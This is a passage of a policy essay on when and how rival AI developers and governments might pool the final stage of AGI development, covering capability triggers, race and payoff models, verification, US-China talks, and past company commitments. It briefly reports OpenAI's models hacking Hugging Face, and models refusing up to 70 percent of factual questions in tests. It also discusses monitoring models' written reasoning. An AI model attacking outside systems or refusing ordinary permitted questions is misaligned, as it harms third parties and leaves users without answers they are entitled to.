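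Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. A stricter reader could disagree, because METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Whether the threshold has been met then depends on whether AI has to supply the whole doubling or only most of it. A company that drafts its own threshold can interpret it and choose the comparison period. METR noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

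A threshold that is uncertain by a few months is still a much better trigger than a phrase like "close to AGI". But the parties would need to agree on the comparison period and the method before anyone knew which answer would suit them.

### How much changes during the talks

If task length in METR's trend doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) during *m* months of negotiation. That is about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two.

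If negotiations began when models could do 27-hour tasks and lasted a year, models would be able to do 270-hour tasks by the end, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. After two years, they would be able to do tasks of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of work. After three years, the time CERN needed, task length would have grown a thousandfold, to tasks that take a person around 13 years. It's hard to know what a 13-year software task would look like, which is a good reason not to take the last figure literally.

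The calculation assumes the trend holds, and it may not. If the doubling time lengthened to six months, two years would bring a 16-fold increase. The doubling time could also shorten as AI does more of the research. An AI that can complete tasks ten times as long is also not necessarily ten times as capable in general.

The same arithmetic can be used to work out how early a trigger has to be. Suppose governments expected to negotiate for two years and wanted the joint project ready before AI could do a month of human work (about 167 hours) on its own. They would have had to start negotiating when models could manage tasks that take people about an hour and 40 minutes. Public models passed that length in 2025, and on the current trend they will manage month-long tasks in about nine and a half months.

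### Starting early or starting late

A late start lets companies keep selling their own products for longer and gives everyone better evidence about what can go wrong. An institution designed in 2023, for example, might have concentrated on chatbots. Hassabis made a similar case about AI rules in October 2026, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". But Kanchwala reports that about a week earlier, in Dublin, Hassabis had warned that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within roughly two years unless safety standards rose.

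Starting the joint project late may spare companies less commercial loss than it appears to. The leading company's models become more valuable as AGI gets nearer, so if companies are unwilling to start early, starting late could be even harder. Early on, nobody knows who will be ahead, so a share in a joint project gives every company some insurance against falling behind.

Starting early also has drawbacks. If AGI turned out to be ten years away, the project might spend those years on systems that outside rivals had made obsolete, and governments would be slower to respond to the next warning. But a treaty, a secure data centre and a staff with security clearance all take time to arrange, and companies can keep working while the talks begin. Governments could therefore start negotiating now and use a measured trigger only to decide when to move the research into the project. This gets most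 of the benefit of an early start at little commercial cost, though the talks might still finish too late.

Lifland and colleagues would instead put an industry-wide pause before an international agreement. The pause would keep the length of tasks AI can complete from growing during negotiations. But companies would be stopping before anyone could reliably check that their rivals had stopped too.

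### Who could announce it?

Even if the treaty sets a numerical threshold, someone has to examine the models and decide whether they have reached it. The companies are badly placed to do this because each sees only its own unreleased models. On 8 September, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had an unreleased model that was stronger than Astra and had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Google and Anthropic presumably learned of this at the same time as the public.

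In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. A trigger that relied on public models could therefore go off months late.

Companies also have reasons to misreport when the final stage begins. The leader gains by staying quiet, while a company that is falling behind gains by declaring the start early, since the joint project would give it access to better models than its own.

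An independent evaluator is the obvious alternative, and the closest precedent is METR's work at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed staff. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

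That would be a serious defect in a scientific paper, but it matters less for a trigger. The other parties only need to know whether a company has crossed the line, and they could accept a yes or no from an evaluator they all trusted. A bigger limitation is that METR assessed only one company, by invitation. An evaluator who could start the collaboration would need to examine every frontier developer at about the same time, including any that didn't want to take part.

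Probably only governments could grant that right. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least give someone outside the company the full evidence. But Congress can't subpoena a laboratory in China, so an American evaluator would have to guess about some of the most important developers. The government that received the evaluator's answer would also have to be willing to act on it. Treasury Secretary Bessent might not want to hear that the final stage should begin, because he thinks that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI.

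## Would a joint final stage be safer, and could rivals agree to one?

A trigger is worth agreeing on only if the collaboration it starts would be safer than the race it replaces. The argument for collaboration is that whoever builds AGI first can expect an enormous reward in money or power, and a company with close rivals risks losing that reward whenever it takes time to test a model and fix what the tests find. It will therefore be tempted to test less than it would if it were alone. If the rivals joined one project, that temptation would go away and the researchers could take the time they need. The project would also get everybody's safety experts, as Brundage hopes.

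Some people inside the companies describe the race similarly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

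Companies can still take some precautions while racing. OpenAI paused part of its development after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, and still released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. The argument for merging concerns much longer delays, such as spending a year understanding one model. Ending the race is probably also a more important benefit of merging than pooling experts, because AI now does a growing share of the research.

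### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the part of the argument about racing. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is set by chance between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so a weaker team can beat a more skilled one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

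A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind which of them wins, and if *e* is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, at

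*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise it. A larger *µ* lowers it, because cutting corners helps a team less when skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's skill. The table shows what their formulas give when *µ* is 1, meaning dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

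| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The rows are useful for comparison, but the percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of *µ*. Merging five teams into two lowers the risk at either level of enmity. Merging them all into one eliminates it, because a team without rivals gains nothing by cutting precautions.

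That last result depends on the assumption that complete precautions bring complete safety. Real researchers might take every precaution they know and still fail. The model therefore supports merging as a way to get people to use the precautions they already have. It doesn't show whether they would find better ones in the time they saved, though Hassabis is confident that they would.

Merging teams increases the risk in one case, when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. This case probably doesn't describe the leading AI companies very well, since they publish test results and know roughly how good their rivals are.

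The model also shows how a partial merger could fail. Five teams that know each other's skills and have an enmity of 0.5 face a risk of 67 percent. Merging them into two teams lowers the risk to 42 percent. But if the two are an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the merger raises enmity to 1, the risk returns to 67 percent. Bessent's view that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead sounds close to an enmity of 1.

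Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. When two fully hostile teams learn how skilled they are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. This complicates cooperation between rivals, because companies that work together or test each other's models learn how close the others are. If the arrangement collapsed, they would go back to racing with that knowledge. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Inspectors could help by reporting what companies use their chips for without revealing how good their models are.

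### Objections to pooling

A joint project that succeeded would control AGI with no rival to keep it in check. Its supporters can reply that a race might also end with one winner, a company answerable mainly to its shareholders. The strength of this reply depends on how large an advantage the first AGI brings. If the advantage is overwhelming, somebody will end up with great power either way, and a council of governments seems better than a single chief executive. If several companies would reach AGI within months of each other, as the current gaps between them suggest, a race would let customers and governments choose between them, and a joint project would remove that choice.

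A single project would also give thieves one very attractive target, but if well guarded it might still be safer than five unevenly guarded companies. Several companies now have models of similar quality, so a thief can pick whichever has the weakest security. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest cutting the project's computers off from the internet, dividing the scientists into compartments and threatening leakers with prison. As evidence that secrecy is possible, they cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which had 130,000 people at its peak. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb.

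Security gets harder as more members join, so Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries help restrict outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust work they couldn't see, and it isn't obvious why they would agree to that.

A third worry is that the project would reach AGI sooner. It would have the best people, and if it combined the companies' computers, it could train a larger model than any of them could alone. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that their consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and stop whenever it couldn't prove a new design safe. Brundage, similarly, wants security and a safety plan first. These rules would work if the members followed them, but governments that had spent billions on the project would want results, and a pause with no end date would be hard to justify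 to their finance ministries. A limit on how much of the pooled computing power could go to training would be easier to enforce than a general promise to be careful.

Merging might also remove useful disagreement. Separate companies try different approaches to safety, and their researchers readily point out rivals' mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that diverse groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central site, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. CERN addresses this problem by having two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, look for the same particles at the Large Hadron Collider with differently designed detectors. Both found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AGI project could likewise have two teams that build separately and test each other's models. Both teams would still answer to the same council, so someone outside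 it would have to catch the council's mistakes.

The remaining objection is that careless developers outside the project would carry on, which could defeat the whole plan. One reply is Belfield's rule that only countries open to inspection may import large numbers of chips. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* also describes this rule.

This might work for a few years. But tighter restrictions give outsiders more reason to make their own chips, and Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of using computing power to control AI. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they can still buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought they were probably many years behind.

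### Is the whole idea a distraction?

The 2026 LessWrong memo that calls for an inspection agency also argues that safety advocates shouldn't spend their time on a CERN for AI. Its author thinks the version politicians might actually fund is a new public laboratory that builds its own models. Without a pause, that laboratory would remain perhaps two or three generations behind the companies and wouldn't make anybody safer. The author doesn't expect much from a centre for safety research either, because it would have no power over the companies.

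The author thinks a joint project would help only if it combined a pause with a merger of the leading companies, and considers this unrealistic. The author argues that the companies' chief executives have too much ego, and that even the French company Mistral, which is well behind the frontier, would resist being merged into a larger project. Because creating a new institution is much easier than merging existing companies, the author would start with an international treaty that sets red lines, meaning things no developer may do, and then create an inspection agency to enforce them.

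The memo's author concedes that they would happily support a credible pause with joint development if one were on offer and brought DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project. Plan A and the idea Hassabis described at Davos are both roughly of this kind. The author therefore disagrees with Hassabis about whether his idea can happen, while the complaint about useless catch-up laboratories applies to the European plans.

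The memo is persuasive about those plans but less so about the order in which countries should act. Its author claims that setting red lines first and creating an institution second matches how nuclear agreements developed, but the IAEA opened in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty wasn't ready for signature until 1968. Inspectors gained experience for a decade before most countries promised not to build a bomb. The author is more convincing when saying that red lines are useless if nobody can check them, and a joint project has the same problem.

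### What would make joining worthwhile

Suppose two developers each decide whether to join a project or race. If both join, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because racing is dangerous and expensive. If one races while the other joins, the racer wins the race to AGI and gets 4, and the one that joined gets 0. The numbers are invented, but they match what the companies' leaders say about their situation.

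| | B joins | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B joins (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, and B has the same one. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had joined.

Rivals who expect to deal with each other again often avoid this trap, because each knows the other can punish cheating later. This threat is less likely to work in the final stage, since a company that reaches AGI alone may not need anyone's goodwill afterwards.

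The alternative is to punish cheating directly. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a developer that races after promising to join, and *F* the penalty it then pays. Racing against a partner that joins now brings 4 − *pF* on average, while joining brings 3. Joining is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* ≥ 1

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be at least 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and at least 10 if they catch one in ten, which is more than everything the cheat hoped to gain. The chance of being caught times the penalty, *pF*, has to cover the difference between the payoffs from cheating and cooperating, and that difference probably grows as AGI gets closer. If a lone racer could expect 9 instead of 4, *pF* would have to be at least 6.

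False alarms make this harder. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability *q*, joining is worth only 3 − *qF*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 1. With a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat and a 30 percent chance of a false accusation, the penalty has to be at least 5 instead of 2. Honest developers would also be less willing to join if they expected to be wrongly penalized fairly often.

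Even good inspections might not get cooperation started. If nobody can enforce the penalty until both developers have joined, a developer that joins first still gets 0 while its rival races. It would then be stable for both to race or for both to join, and they would have to switch from racing to joining together. This partly supports Hassabis's insistence that everybody has to agree, at least on when to join.

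Verification therefore has to detect secret training reliably without accusing many honest developers. It also has to detect it early, because fining a company that already has AGI, or cutting off its chips, might achieve very little.

Sastry and colleagues suggest several tools for this, including an international register of AI chips and ways to monitor what data centres are doing without exposing private data. They also suggest giving several parties joint control over risky training runs, so that none of them could start one alone. When they wrote in 2024, governments and companies were already piloting some of their ideas, but others still needed basic research.

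A joint project might be easier to check than a slowdown. Under a slowdown, every company keeps its data centres and continues training, so inspectors have to tell permitted training from training that is too fast. If all frontier training happened inside one project, any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. But companies would still need huge data centres to serve their customers, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was secretly training a model in one.

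Critics doubt that this will ever happen. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance", even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later, Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, which makes this prediction look a little too confident. But he has only expressed support, and neither he nor anyone else has yet had to give anything up for a slowdown.

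### The United States and China

Hassabis sees no use in a pause unless the whole world agrees, but in the race model a partial agreement helps as long as it doesn't make the remaining rivals more hostile. Whether an American or Western project would help therefore depends largely on how China reacts and how far behind it is.

In April, Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. That would leave a Western project little time for extra safety work. The chip controls Amodei argues for make sense as an attempt to lengthen the lead. A project that was two years ahead could take the time to be careful even if China never joined. But controls leave less to bargain with and increase hostility, and they become less useful once China can make enough good chips of its own.

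The US government has followed Amodei's advice on chips but not his advice on slowing down. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that the Chinese wouldn't pause either.

In the payoff example, this is correct reasoning for someone who is sure that the other side will race. But a Chinese official could reason the same way about the Americans, and both countries would then race, making both beliefs true. Bessent's earlier remarks also fit badly with his certainty. During the Beijing summit in May, he said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A country that expects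 to lose a race has more reason to call it off. The leader may be harder to persuade, and the United States also has domestic reasons to continue. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

Chinese leaders have mostly sounded more willing to accept limits. Premier Li Qiang has said that AI development needs a red line, and in July 2025 he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and share the technology more widely. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control when he visited the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of US-China relations, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*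 (2026).

These statements are encouraging but commit China to little. Li's organisation would not build AGI jointly, and neither he nor Xi has offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Beijing might also favour limits mainly because they would slow the Americans down. Its response to a specific offer of mutual inspection would be much better evidence of what it wants, but the United States hasn't made such an offer.

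The two governments are at least talking. A week after rejecting a pause, the administration said it was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). At the September summit in Washington, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They couldn't agree on what to call the subject, and the White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text used "AI" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

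Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help prepare for an agreement, since two governments can't enforce a limit on dangerous models if they measure danger differently. The incident channel is less relevant to a joint project. It could help after an accident, but a government secretly training a model would be unlikely to use it to report itself.

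Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails". Trump then said they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology.

Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the new pledge will work. The pledge would also require little sacrifice from either army, because generals presumably want to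 make their own decisions about major attacks.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing they have agreed to so far would limit how fast either country develops AI, let alone combine the two countries' research. But in May they were only discussing guardrails, and by November they had a dialogue and a plan for a direct channel. At that rate, they might have the basis for an inspection agreement in a few years, about when Hassabis expects AGI to arrive.

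### How rivals already work together

Companies have gone further than governments in some respects. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out. They called this monitoring a valuable but fragile way to catch bad behaviour, and asked developers to consider how their training methods might weaken it. Shane Legg and Jakub Pachocki were among the co-authors, which shows that senior people from rival companies can agree in public about a technical danger.

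They didn't agree to give anything up, though. The paper bound no company to avoid training methods that make the reasoning less readable.

The best example of companies checking each other also comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Both companies let a competitor publish unflattering findings about their products.

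This supports the idea that rivals make good independent checkers, since each company had tests that the other lacked. It is only weak evidence that they would share the final stage. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to slow down or reveal much about what it was building next. Companies have since signed up to more cooperation, including this year's employee statement and the planned Standards Authority, but these also leave every company free to train whatever it likes.

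In the payoff example, companies have so far cooperated where racing ahead would have gained them almost nothing. A harder test would be for two of them to examine each other's unreleased models and for one to delay a launch because of what its rival found.

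## Have AI developers bound themselves to share or hand over AGI before?

AI companies have promised before to give up something valuable if AGI came close. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed that a special board would control any AGI DeepMind built. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that was about to reach AGI first, and a year later it excluded AGI from the rights it sold to Microsoft. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Only OpenAI's 2018 promise appears to be still in force, and OpenAI has never acted on it.

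### DeepMind's ethics board

Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of its purchase of DeepMind. The public learned of this from a leak, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it. Three years after the sale, DeepMind was still refusing to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, according to a Guardian article on the Oxford Martin School's website.

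Hodson gave a much fuller account in *DeepMind and Google* (2019). He reported that the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of the ethics board. All three of DeepMind's founders reportedly sat on that board.

The board's existence is well established, but the terms about AGI come from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, who told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second unnamed source said the founders were on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Hodson's account doesn't define AGI or explain who would decide that DeepMind had built it.

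DeepMind was the obvious party to enforce the agreement, but after the sale Google owned it. DeepMind also needed Google's money, having lost £282 million in 2017. Both made it hard for DeepMind to take its only shareholder to court. Hodson thought Hassabis had other leverage, including the loyalty of his researchers, who might leave for a competitor if Google treated him badly. Such leverage is real, but it isn't a legal right, and it would weaken if Google built a strong AI team of its own.

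DeepMind's health work was an early test of the company's promises. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, who ran that work, wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. He also set up an independent panel to review the work. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was mostly for show. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director but hadn't got them. The panel's chair disagreed, saying that members' freedom to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

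In November 2018, Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The panel could criticise this but not prevent it. The hospitals had more power because they had contracts, which DeepMind told Hodson would move to Google only with their consent.

DeepMind's senior managers also spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Verge added that a different ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work, and noted that the Journal's report didn't mention what happened to the original board.

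The 2014 agreement may still be in force, since nobody has announced its end, but it would now be very hard to apply. It was based on DeepMind's technology being separate from Google's, which stopped being true once Hassabis took charge of all Google's AI work. If Gemini became AGI, someone would have to work out which part of it counted as DeepMind's and, with Suleyman now at Microsoft, who was left to control it.

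### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The Charter warns that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

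This is the closest any leading developer has come to promising to hand over the final stage. It requires no treaty and nothing from the rival. If every developer had made and kept the same promise, all the rest would have helped whichever one was in the lead, which is fairly close to the joint project Hassabis wants.

In April 2026 it became unclear whether OpenAI's promise still stood, because Altman left it out of the five principles he set out for the company in *Our principles* (2026). Euronews concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. It also quoted a post from the same month on Altman's personal blog, in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had been willing to let one careful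 project have AGI.

Altman still expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes any further. That is quite close to what Hassabis describes. But it is a forecast that doesn't specify what would trigger such a period, and OpenAI would decide for itself when one had begun.

OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter, though, so Euronews went too far. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found in September that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the promise in it. The campaign also found that OpenAI had given little public sign of how it now regards the promise.

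#### Who could enforce it

OpenAI may not be free to delete the clause. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its nonprofit. To do this, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and both asked for commitments about the Charter. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists, among the conditions, that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. A San Francisco court settles any disputes under that agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

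So two public officials now have some standing to complain, which is more than anyone had in 2018, though it is unclear how much they could do. The California agreement requires OpenAI to publish the Charter "as published" on its website, but the agreement doesn't include a copy of the text. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but changes to the Charter aren't among them. The project OpenAI was supposed to assist isn't a party to the agreement, so it probably couldn't sue.

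Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the Charter an important concession, but pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

The restructuring also changed how OpenAI has to weigh the promise against profit. The operating agreement of its earlier for-profit arm put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make money, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Now directors have to disregard shareholders' financial interests only on "safety and security issues". They can therefore refuse to help a rival because of the cost to shareholders, unless helping counts as such an issue. As of September, OpenAI hadn't publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

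The nonprofit could press the company to keep the promise, but it has reasons not to. At the time of the restructuring, it owned 26 percent of the company, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The shares would be unlikely to rise that much if the company stopped competing. In September, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

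#### Room for refusal

OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. It could easily fault any current candidate, for instance by citing Google's military contracts or the pause commitment Anthropic dropped this year. OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that it was the more careful company, because its own models hacked Hugging Face, but the Charter doesn't require that comparison.

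The promise to assist a rival also applies only if the rival is ahead. Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If a company expects to reach AGI first, it has no rival to assist. Altman would also like people to agree that AGI is already here, and if it is, the promise no longer applies.

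Even if OpenAI were willing to help, it would need an agreement with the other project, which might not want its help. The Charter also doesn't define assistance. Lending the other project its data centres would qualify, but so might sharing some safety research while continuing to work on its own products.

The Charter's example trigger is a better-than-even chance that one project will succeed within two years. Legg's 65 percent chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 is above that threshold, but it doesn't show that any project has met the trigger, because he was forecasting for the whole field. If three developers were equally likely to get there first, each would have about a 22 percent chance. Even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years, each would have only a 33 percent chance of being first. OpenAI made the promise because it feared a close race, but in a close race the trigger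 might never be met, since no single project may ever have better-than-even odds.

Perhaps "success" in OpenAI's Charter should be read as building AGI within two years, whether or not the project is the first to do so. On that reading, several rivals could have more than a 50 percent chance of success at the same time. OpenAI would then have to choose which one to help, but the Charter provides no way of choosing.

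### Microsoft and the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) collected seven years of public descriptions of this arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI promised that its biggest investor wouldn't own AGI, but it didn't promise to share AGI with anybody. As Not For Private Gain notes, this left OpenAI free to decide that selling AGI wasn't in humanity's interest.

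A contract like this needs a legally workable definition of AGI. The Information reported in December 2024, as quoted second-hand by Willison, that the companies had agreed on one in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Accountants could argue about such a profit figure, but they would agree on what it measured. It is a strange measure of intelligence, though, because an AI that cured several diseases might not qualify if OpenAI gave the cures away, while a very popular shopping assistant might. The definition also removed most of the sacrifice for Microsoft. As one of those early investors, Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI's systems were able to earn it everything it was owed.

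In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Not For Private Gain considered the new terms a loss, because Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI. OpenAI had also once said that its nonprofit would govern AGI, but after the restructuring the nonprofit had no such right beyond its safety powers and its power over the company's board.

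A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process remained the same, but the terms announced on 27 April appear to have dropped both. Under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

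This was a little over four months before OpenAI's leaders began to speak openly of AGI's arrival. If the clause had still been in force, a declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and its decision would have affected large sums for OpenAI and Microsoft. Anyone designing a trigger for a joint project would have learned a great deal from watching it work. Executives can now declare AGI whenever they like, because doing so no longer seems to have any effect under these contracts.

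The Microsoft clause and the Charter clause both depend on AGI, but only the Microsoft clause was part of a contract. Microsoft had paid for its rights and could have sued if OpenAI had declared AGI just to escape the deal, so both companies had a reason to define the term. They first left it undefined, then tied it to a sum of money, and later agreed on a panel and a procedure for deciding whether AGI had been reached. The Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison, and nobody had a financial reason to ask what "comes close" meant.

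But a contract protects only the people who sign it. The public arguably had the most to gain from keeping AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence, and it was not a party to the contract. Once OpenAI wanted more freedom to sell elsewhere and Microsoft wanted certainty, the two companies could negotiate the clause away.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic never offered to hand over AGI, but in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training of more powerful models, at its own expense, if it did not yet have the safeguards the policy required for their abilities. Anthropic would test its models for specified dangerous abilities, and each level of ability required a matching level of security and control.

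Only Anthropic could enforce the policy, because no customer, rival or regulator had signed anything. The company's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of its directors.

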